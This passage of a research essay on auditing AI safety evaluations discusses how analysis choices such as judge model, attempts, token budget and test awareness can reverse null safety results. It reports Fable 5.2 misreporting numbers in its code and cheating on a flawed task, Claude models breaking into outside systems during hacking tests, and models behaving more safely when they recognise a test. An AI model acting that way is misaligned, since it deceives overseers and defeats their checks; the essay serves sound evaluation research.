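In the same experiments, peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a larger set of tasks, and the automated graders flagged a few runs that at first looked like false alarms. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, so the graders were right. Auditors who overrule a grader after skimming the model's explanation could create a null result that the full record would contradict.

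Other checks need access to the model's internal states. Anthropic used such access to measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with scores of 6 or more indicating that the awareness affected something the model did. The judge gave 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts a score of 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) mainly criticises the card for giving little or no information about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

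That omission makes a finding of no violations in these transcripts harder to interpret. If 1,000 independent transcripts contained no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate would be 0.30%. But if awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices in 430 of them, an auditor might reasonably exclude those as poor evidence about ordinary use. The remaining 570 give an upper limit of 0.52%, so this one change would remove the support for a claim that the rate is below 0.4%. The auditor would need the score for each transcript to run this check, and would ideally run the model again without the cues that revealed the test.

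### What auditors can see from inside

Outside evaluators get more access than the public, but usually for a narrower purpose than auditing the whole system card. METR (2026) reported that, for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire, made a staff member available for interview, and provided ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. METR concentrated on whether the model could speed up AI research. In its summary for Opus 5.5, METR (2026) states that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds and did not assess the model's alignment. METR's presence in a system card therefore does not confirm the card's other null results.

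METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and METR later referred to the version it tested as "Model 3 Early". The model version is an analysis choice too, so an auditor who wants to check the released model has to rerun the baseline on it or find out what changed after METR's test.

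In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

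An auditor can publish a minimum change count even if some details must be redacted. If rewording a biology prompt reverses a result, the auditor can withhold the prompt and still disclose that changing the wording was enough. The limits on scope and timing are more serious. An assessor permitted to study only AI research can't check a biology result, and a reversal published three months after release comes too late to affect the release decision.

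Preparing for an audit can also expose an omission before the auditor starts. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search used to select those transcripts missed some tests in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and the missed tests included a fourth incident.

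Anthropic then widened the scan to about 481 million transcripts. A filter first selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The new null result covers many more transcripts, but it depends heavily on the filter, which excluded 98% of them from review.

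Finding all four known incidents again is weak evidence that the method works, because a method that catches only half of all incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same company, so they may have been unusually similar. Reading a random sample of the excluded transcripts would add little, since even a million clean ones would be consistent with about 1,400 missed incidents among the other 471 million. An auditor would learn more by planting artificial records of break-ins, in various formats, and counting how many the filter catches.

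Time limits how many such checks a reviewer can run. Anthropic set its initial agreement with METR at eight weeks and said it intended to extend this for as long as METR considered necessary. Eight weeks is enough to rescore many transcripts, but perhaps not to repeat an exercise with human teams.

### A null result with two opposite flips

An auditor with access still needs to know what to rerun. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records the choices behind a reported rate in a written specification. The choices include how the behaviour is defined, how the test cases are designed, which models play the user and the judge, and how much evidence the judge needs before flagging a violation. The software saves the output of each stage, so an auditor can change the judge and rescore the same conversations without running the tested model again.

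Fogliato and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tried this on a test of deception by GPT-5.5. Grok 4.3 played the user in 120 conversations, and GPT-5.5 judged them against ten criteria. It rated 82% as compliant. Repeating the judging five times gave 81% to 83%, while three new sets of conversations from the same test cases gave 82% to 87%. The team treated changes of that size as noise. Several other choices had larger effects. Having GPT-5.5 play the user raised the rate above 90%, and so did requiring stronger evidence of a violation. Using Grok as the judge raised it to 95%.

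Using Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge gave 80%, close to the original result. But Opus and GPT-5.5 disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations. Of the 36 that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10. A conclusion can therefore stay the same after a change of judge even when the two judges flag mostly different conversations.

The team also audited Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 with all three judges. Their figures are enough to calculate a minimum change count. Suppose a laboratory had chosen Grok as the judge and compared GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7. The p values below are approximate and were calculated as if the conversations were independent.

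| Judge | GPT-5.5 compliant | Opus 4.7 compliant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (baseline) | 95% | 99% | No significant difference (p = 0.12) |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | GPT-5.5 significantly better (p < 0.01) |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | Opus 4.7 significantly better (p < 0.001) |

Changing one analysis choice is enough to reverse the result, and the two analyses that show this support opposite conclusions. Someone who wanted to criticise either company could publish one and leave out the other. A reader who saw both would know to trust neither until people had labelled the disputed conversations. Fogliato and colleagues recommend caution when a difference between systems is smaller than the shift that reasonable alternative specifications produce.

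Written specifications of this kind would help developers meet existing rules, but following those rules may not produce a count of the analysis choices that would reverse a result. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks developers of the most capable models for valid and reproducible evaluations. Reproducing a result means getting it again from the same specification, which a laboratory can do without trying a different one.

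### The audit in order

The procedure below draws on the cases described so far and is not an established protocol. The order of the steps matters because an auditor who sees results early can adjust the list to suit them, as the agents studying immigration did.

1. The auditor writes down the exact claim and the flip rule, including the limit, the statistic and the direction that would count against the developer. The rule should allow for an inconclusive result.
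2. The auditor lists the choices and their options, with a reason for each, and records which changes would alter the question. The developer and at least one independent specialist can propose additions. AI agents can help draft the list, preferably agents built on several different models. The auditor then publishes the list, or deposits a dated copy if it contains dangerous details.
3. The auditor reruns the baseline several times. If the published result doesn't reappear, the audit stops until someone finds out why. If it does, the spread between runs shows how much of any later change could be noise.
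4. The auditor tests every single change, including those that seem unlikely to matter. The cheapest come first, such as rescoring saved transcripts, but the auditor finishes the whole set even after finding a flip.
5. If no single change flips the claim, the auditor tests every pair. If no pair does either, the finding is "no flip within two changes on this list".
6. The auditor repeats each flip on new test items and corrects for the number of specifications tried. People then read the cases that changed and look for the cause, which may be a programming error like the tie-breaking rule in the job-training study.
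7. The auditor publishes the count, every witness at that distance, the full list and any specifications that failed to run.

The workload is manageable for a moderate list of choices. Seven choices with three options each produce 2,187 specifications, but only 14 single changes and 84 pairs. Most of the work comes from changes to the prompt, scaffold or simulated user, which require new runs of the tested model. If the budget runs out during step 5, the auditor can still report that no single change flips the claim and list the untested pairs.

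Step 4 is worth completing because the first flip may not be the most informative. In the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, an audit that stopped after one alternative judge would have been misleading, and the company it favoured would have depended on which judge was tested first.

### Gaming the count, in both directions

A developer who wants a high count can leave options out, since adding options can never raise the count. Omissions may also be innocent, as with the transcripts that Anthropic's first scan missed. The best protection is to let people who had no part in the original evaluation add options before anyone sees results, and to publish every rejected option with the reason for rejecting it. If a critic later finds a legitimate option that was left out, the auditor runs it and updates the count.

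Merging choices can lower the count and splitting them can raise it, as with the HarmBench judge prompts. Both are harder to detect because the specifications can stay the same. A workable default is Balaji and colleagues' test, under which two options belong to the same choice if one analyst could not use both in the same analysis. The auditor should fix the divisions in step 2 and run any new combinations that a split creates. If reasonable people still disagree about a division, the auditor should publish the count under each version so that readers can see that "three changes" and "one change" describe the same flip.

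The baseline needs a different rule, since the developer chose it before the audit began. The auditor has to count changes from the specification behind the published claim, because the audit is examining that claim. But a weak test can be a very stable baseline. Grok gave all three models near-perfect scores, which would suit a laboratory that hoped to find no difference. The auditor should therefore repeat the count from at least one other defensible baseline, chosen in advance as the one most likely to reveal harm. The report should also give the smallest difference or harm rate that each baseline could reliably detect. If the stronger baseline already contradicts the claim, that matters more to readers than the original count.

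A critic who dislikes a developer can also abuse the method by finding a judge that flags harmless answers and using it to flip a null result. The critic could then truthfully say that the developer's safety claim depends on a single choice, but readers would learn almost nothing about the model. An alternative therefore has to pass the same checks as the baseline before it goes on the list. If the alternative is a new judge, auditors should measure its errors against human labels on a separate set of answers, including answers that the baseline judge passed. If it changes the data, they should check that the new records still fit the question, a check that the AI agent's reversal of the bone cancer result would fail.

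This rule shouldn't be used to exclude options just because they are inconvenient. Where the developer and the critic disagree about an option, the auditor can report two counts, one for the options both accept and one that includes the disputed ones. Suppose a claim holds under every single change and every pair of changes on the agreed list, but flips after one disputed change of judge. The auditor should then report "at least three changes on the agreed list, or one if the second judge is acceptable". Human labellers can help settle whether the second judge is acceptable, starting with the conversations on which the two judges disagree.

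## Where counting separate choices fails in AI evaluation

The audit procedure treats an evaluation as a list of separate choices with a few options each. That description suits a regression better than an AI evaluation, partly because changing an AI evaluation often produces new data. The cases so far differ in what stayed the same when something changed:

| Case | What stayed the same | What changed | Result of a change |
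|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane and job-training studies | The data | The analysis | A new estimate from old data |
| Fragility Index | The analysis | Some patients' outcomes | A hypothetical trial |
| HarmBench judge prompts | The answers and the judge model | The judge's instructions | New verdicts on old answers |
| Immigration agents | The data and the question | The agent's stated belief | New analyses of old data |
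| AISI's hacking exercises | The model and the exercises | The task description | New runs |
| Fable 5.2's cheating task | The model and the task | One added line | New runs |

Rerunning the job-training baseline gives the same $3,807 loss, so any reversal must come from the changed choice. But the count in the hacking exercises would probably vary slightly from run to run, even with the same wording.

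### Settings that run on a scale

The minimum change count treats any new option as one change, however far it is from the baseline. This is a problem when a setting can vary by degree, such as the number of attempts an attacker makes. Suppose each attempt on a prompt has an independent 1% chance of success, so the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^k. A developer tests one attempt per prompt and claims that attackers succeed on fewer than 10% of prompts.

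| Attempts per prompt | Prompts with a success | Changes from baseline | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0 | Holds |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 | Holds |
| 11 | 10.5% | 1 | Fails |
| 50 | 39.5% | 1 | Fails |

The count is one whether the list offers 11 attempts or 50, and infinite if the list stops at 10. Reporting the breaking value, the setting at which the claim first fails, is more informative. Here it is 11 attempts, and readers can judge whether an attacker would try that many times. The breaking value also needs an interval. If the 1% success rate came from 20 successes in 2,000 independent attempts, its 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%, so the breaking value could be anywhere from 7 to 18 attempts.

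Auditors should measure how the success rate rises with repeated attempts, because extrapolating from a single attempt assumes that every prompt is equally hard. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents try each of 500 programming tasks ten times. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in a typical single attempt. If it had the same chance of solving every task, it would solve 88% of them within five attempts, but the measured figure was 52.9%. Extrapolation can therefore make a claim look more fragile than it is.

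Token budgets raise the same problem. A token budget limits how many tokens, which are words or parts of words, a model can read and write during a task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI analysed ten models' attempts at 71 hacking exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). All ten models were still improving at that limit. If a model's score stayed below a threshold in such a test, the laboratory could report that it stays below the threshold up to 50 million tokens, but would not know the breaking value.

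Hitting a token limit is weak evidence that the limit caused an agent's failure. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one agent ran out of tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, yet a much higher limit barely raised its success rate.

The breaking value for one setting can also depend on the value of another. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) describes nine ways of dividing the same 10,000 tokens between writing, running and reviewing code. Depending on the division, the system solved between 1 and 14 of 15 hard tasks. When two settings interact like this, an auditor can plot the boundary between the combinations that support the claim and those that break it. The economists Masten and Poirier call this boundary a breakdown frontier, and Dang and colleagues describe the economists' work as a continuous relative of their own.

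### Reruns that flip with nothing changed

Suppose each of 400 requests has a 19% chance of drawing a harmful answer, and a developer claims a harmful rate below 20%. A run contradicts the claim if it contains at least 80 harmful answers. The expected number is 76, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.19 × 0.81), or about 7.8, so roughly one run in three contradicts the claim. An auditor who tries five changes, each in a new run, has about an 86% chance of seeing at least one contradict the claim and reporting that a single change reverses the result, even if none of the changes has any effect.

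This example has the largest possible rerun noise for a 19% rate, because every request has the same chance of drawing a harmful answer. If 76 requests always drew a harmful answer and the others never did, every run would give exactly 19%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes this noise, which comes from generating new answers to the same questions, from the noise of having only a sample of possible questions. Repeated runs reduce only the first kind.

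Rerun noise is large enough to matter. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. For each combination, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the differences, because small variations in hardware calculations can still change a word. One changed word early in a run can lead an agent to a different solution. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports similar instability in refusals. Judging each prompt by a single answer misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and the paper recommends at least ten answers per prompt for decisions about release.

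The remedy is to repeat the baseline first, as in the third step of the audit. Averaging five runs of the 400 requests lowers the chance of a false break from about 33% to 13%, and averaging about 11 runs lowers it below 5%. The auditor can then compare the baseline and the changed version request by request on the same set, which also removes much of the noise from differences between requests.

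### One name for many changes

Suppose a model scores 70% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for its developer's models. If the developer used the standard setup to claim that the model scores below 80%, switching setups would reverse the claim and count as one change. But a setup can include the instructions, the tools, and how the program stores earlier moves, so a reader can't tell from the count whether the gain came from one small adjustment or a dozen large ones.

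The AISI study of token budgets combined larger budgets with automatic summaries of earlier work and up to 999 submissions per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues then estimated how much models gained from a larger budget and how much they gained from resubmitting answers. The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain from larger budget | Average gain from resubmitting |
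|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, making the computing budget hundreds of times larger barely raised the score, while resubmitting raised it by 14 points. The budget seems to matter more on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, but that estimate is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. An auditor who recorded "more computing" as the witness would be wrong about HealthBench, even if right about FrontierMath.

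Even allowing a model to resubmit answers involves more than one choice. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, resubmission added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. The scoring also gave credit if any submission was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the version without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

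An auditor who knows what a bundle contains should test its parts separately, first adding each one to the standard setup and then removing each one from the adapted setup. For six parts this takes 12 tests, while testing every combination would take 64. Both sets of tests are needed because two parts may help only when used together. Adding either one alone then produces no gain, but removing either one loses it. If the developer won't disclose the parts, the auditor can report only that one named change of unknown size reverses the claim.

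### Benchmarks that move together

A report may list low harm rates on several benchmarks as if each were separate support for the same conclusion. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested how separate such scores are by running up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Two of the four authors work at AISI. They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, and treated each model as a test-taker and each safe response as a correct answer. The probability that a model passes an item is

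1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's level of the trait that the benchmark measures, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models above that difficulty from those below it. The team estimated θ for each model on each benchmark, then looked for common patterns in the 134 models with complete scores.

One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so models' levels on one predict about 79% of the variation on the other. Both had strong negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the shared factor refusal strictness.

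Replacing HarmBench with SORRY-Bench formally counts as changing the test items, but a null result that survives the change has passed nearly the same test twice. Similarly, if a claim requires low harm rates on at least two of three benchmarks, a single change that makes the model less strict about refusals could push all three over the limit, even though reversing the claim may appear to require two separate failures.

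A shared scoring method can have the same effect. The study's third factor, contextual harm, links AdvBench with a set of health questions, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by simple text matching. Their correlation of 0.58 may therefore partly reflect the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names summarise patterns and don't necessarily describe validated traits. They also couldn't clearly determine whether there are two factors or three.

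Scorer errors tend to cluster in particular kinds of request, so they can recur wherever those requests appear. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared scorers with human labels on attacks against Llama-2 and Llama-3. The two models had similar attack success rates under the human labels, 4.2% and 5.0%. HarmBench's own classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, and 14 of those 16 involved misinformation. A laboratory that used this classifier on three benchmarks with many misinformation requests could get three low attack success rates, all because the classifier misses successful misinformation attacks.

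An auditor can reduce this problem by grouping benchmarks that measure the same trait and counting a change of judge as one choice, applied to every benchmark that uses that judge. The report should then give a separate result for each trait. Item response theory can also reduce the number of test items needed for a broad search. About ten items, chosen one at a time to suit the model, were enough to rank models on HarmBench almost as the full benchmark does. However, a 25-item test of refusal strictness had a typical error of 4.7 points. Such tests can help an auditor find specifications worth running in full, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish a rate of 19% from one of 21%.

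### When the alternative measures something else

McFadyen and colleagues point out that low-budget results are informative about misuse by people with few resources, and high-budget results about what well-funded groups could achieve. A finding that a model can't complete an attack with 64,000 tokens may therefore hold for an amateur even if the attack succeeds with 5 million. Which attackers a result applies to also depends on the feedback they get. An attacker can check whether a stolen password works, but may be unable to tell which of 20 suggested recipes is correct.

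Changing an evaluation's format can also change the research question. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the apparent effect of one scaffold may have come from turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. The best available approach in such cases is still the one used for jobs and percentage growth in the minimum-wage study, which is to keep a separate count for each research question. The auditor should state the attacker's budget, attempts and feedback in the claim before listing any options.

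The correlation between two benchmarks is a partial check on whether they measure the same thing. Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01 across models, so a truthfulness benchmark is not an alternative to HarmBench. A high correlation is less conclusive, because two benchmarks can rank models in the same order even though one contains much harder requests. A limit of 5% on one may then correspond to 15% on the other.

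### Models that recognise the test

A change can also alter a result by affecting whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of the runs it recognises as tests and 30% of the others. If it recognises 85% of runs, its overall cheating rate is 8.75%. An auditor then replaces the invented company names in the task with realistic ones, and the model recognises only 75% of runs. Its cheating rate rises to 11.25%, so a claim of "below 10%" no longer holds. The auditor would record the company names as the witness, although they mattered only because they made the test easier to recognise.

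A more worrying case is when every specification on the list still looks like a test to the model, because the count can then be infinite even if the model misbehaves in ordinary use. peralice found that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments of a benchmark designed to tempt models. But it did cheat on a control, a programming task from another benchmark, and the flaws in that task were not a deliberate trap. One task isn't enough to show how common this is.

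Findings differ on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that open-weight models' benchmark answers changed little when the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. Aranguri and Bloom, by contrast, found that such statements made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. A third group trained models on documents about how evaluations work. These models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test, so searching their reasoning for signs of recognition would miss the effect.

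*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, so these tests overstated the problem. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. An auditor who told the agent only that it was being evaluated could have concluded that awareness didn't matter.

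This may help explain why one added line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating so much in peralice's experiment. The line revealed that the task was a test and also hinted at the test's purpose, and nobody appears to have tested these two changes separately. The models also differ, so the results may not conflict.

For each specification, the auditor should measure both the outcome and whether the model recognised the test, and compare behaviour with and without cues that reveal the test. Cheema suggests the term "evaluation sensitivity" for how much the behaviour changes. Asking a model afterwards whether a conversation was a test is a poor substitute. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the test at the time. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* instead has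 a new model continue real conversations with personal details removed. This should make the test harder to recognise, but ordinary conversations contain few attempts at rare, serious harms.

Item response theory can help catch models that behave unusually well when tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then looked for answer patterns that were improbable for a model of that overall level. With the false alarm rate set at 10%, this check flagged 90% of runs when the extra caution applied to one category of harm, but only 35% when it applied to everything. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier scores raised detection to at least 94% in both cases. These models were following an instruction, so a model trained to avoid detection could be much harder to catch.

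### Variance shares, hierarchical models and weights

Some of these problems have better-developed statistical treatments. A variance-component analysis divides the variation in scores between its sources, such as the model under test (the system), the items, the judge and random differences between runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies this to benchmarks scored by language models. In the standard version of the method, the error variance when comparing systems is

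σ²(system × item)/n_i + σ²(system × judge)/n_j + σ²(system × item × judge)/(n_i n_j) + σ²(rerun)/(n_i n_j n_r),

where n_i is the number of items, n_j the number of judges, and n_r the number of runs for each item and judge. The second term covers judges that favour particular systems, and adding items doesn't reduce it. Suppose one judge contributes an error of 3 points through such favouritism, and differences between 400 items contribute another 2. The total error is √(9 + 4), or 3.6 points. Using 4,000 items lowers it only to 3.1, while using four judges lowers it to 2.5.

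Differences between judges can cause much of the variation in scores. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), they accounted for about 26% of the variance in a Claude model's individual scores, slightly more than differences between the test scenarios. The method handles rerun noise well if the evaluator runs each item more than once. With single runs, it can't separate random noise from real interactions between system, item and judge.

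But variance shares don't measure how far the baseline is from the limit. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, yet some scaffolds made models significantly less safe. Whether a source of variation can reverse a claim depends on how close the claim is to its limit, not just on how much variation the source explains. Variance shares also don't provide a witness, so a reader can't tell which option to dispute.

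A hierarchical model goes further by treating the tested options as samples from a wider population and estimating how much that population varies. It can then predict the result for an untried option, which is more informative than a count of one. As a rough illustration, DeepSeek V3's harmful rates under Zhang's twelve judge prompts average 26.2%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. If the twelve were a random sample of reasonable prompts, and the rates under such prompts followed a bell curve, a new prompt would put DeepSeek below 20% only about a quarter of the time.

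The sampling assumption is hard to defend, because Zhang wrote the prompts to a plan and several share features that affect the rate. Samples are also often very small. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, treats three prompting strategies as samples from a broader set and uses a model of this kind to argue that the choice of prompt matters little. Even in the simplest case, with three options drawn at random and measured without error, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it. The prediction also averages over the population, so one legitimate correction to the baseline may get no more weight than an arbitrary rewording.

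Weighting the changes stays closest to the original count and still identifies a witness. An auditor could assign a weight of one to every tenfold increase in attempts, so that going from one attempt to 11 has a weight of 1.04 and going to 50 has a weight of 1.70. A bundle's weight could be the sum of the weights of its parts. This loses some of the guarantees from the job-training study. Dang and colleagues' lower limit on what a longer list could show relies on whole-number distances, so it no longer applies directly. Weights also don't address rerun noise or a model that recognises the test, and there is no agreed way to decide whether ten times as many attempts is a larger change than a new judge.
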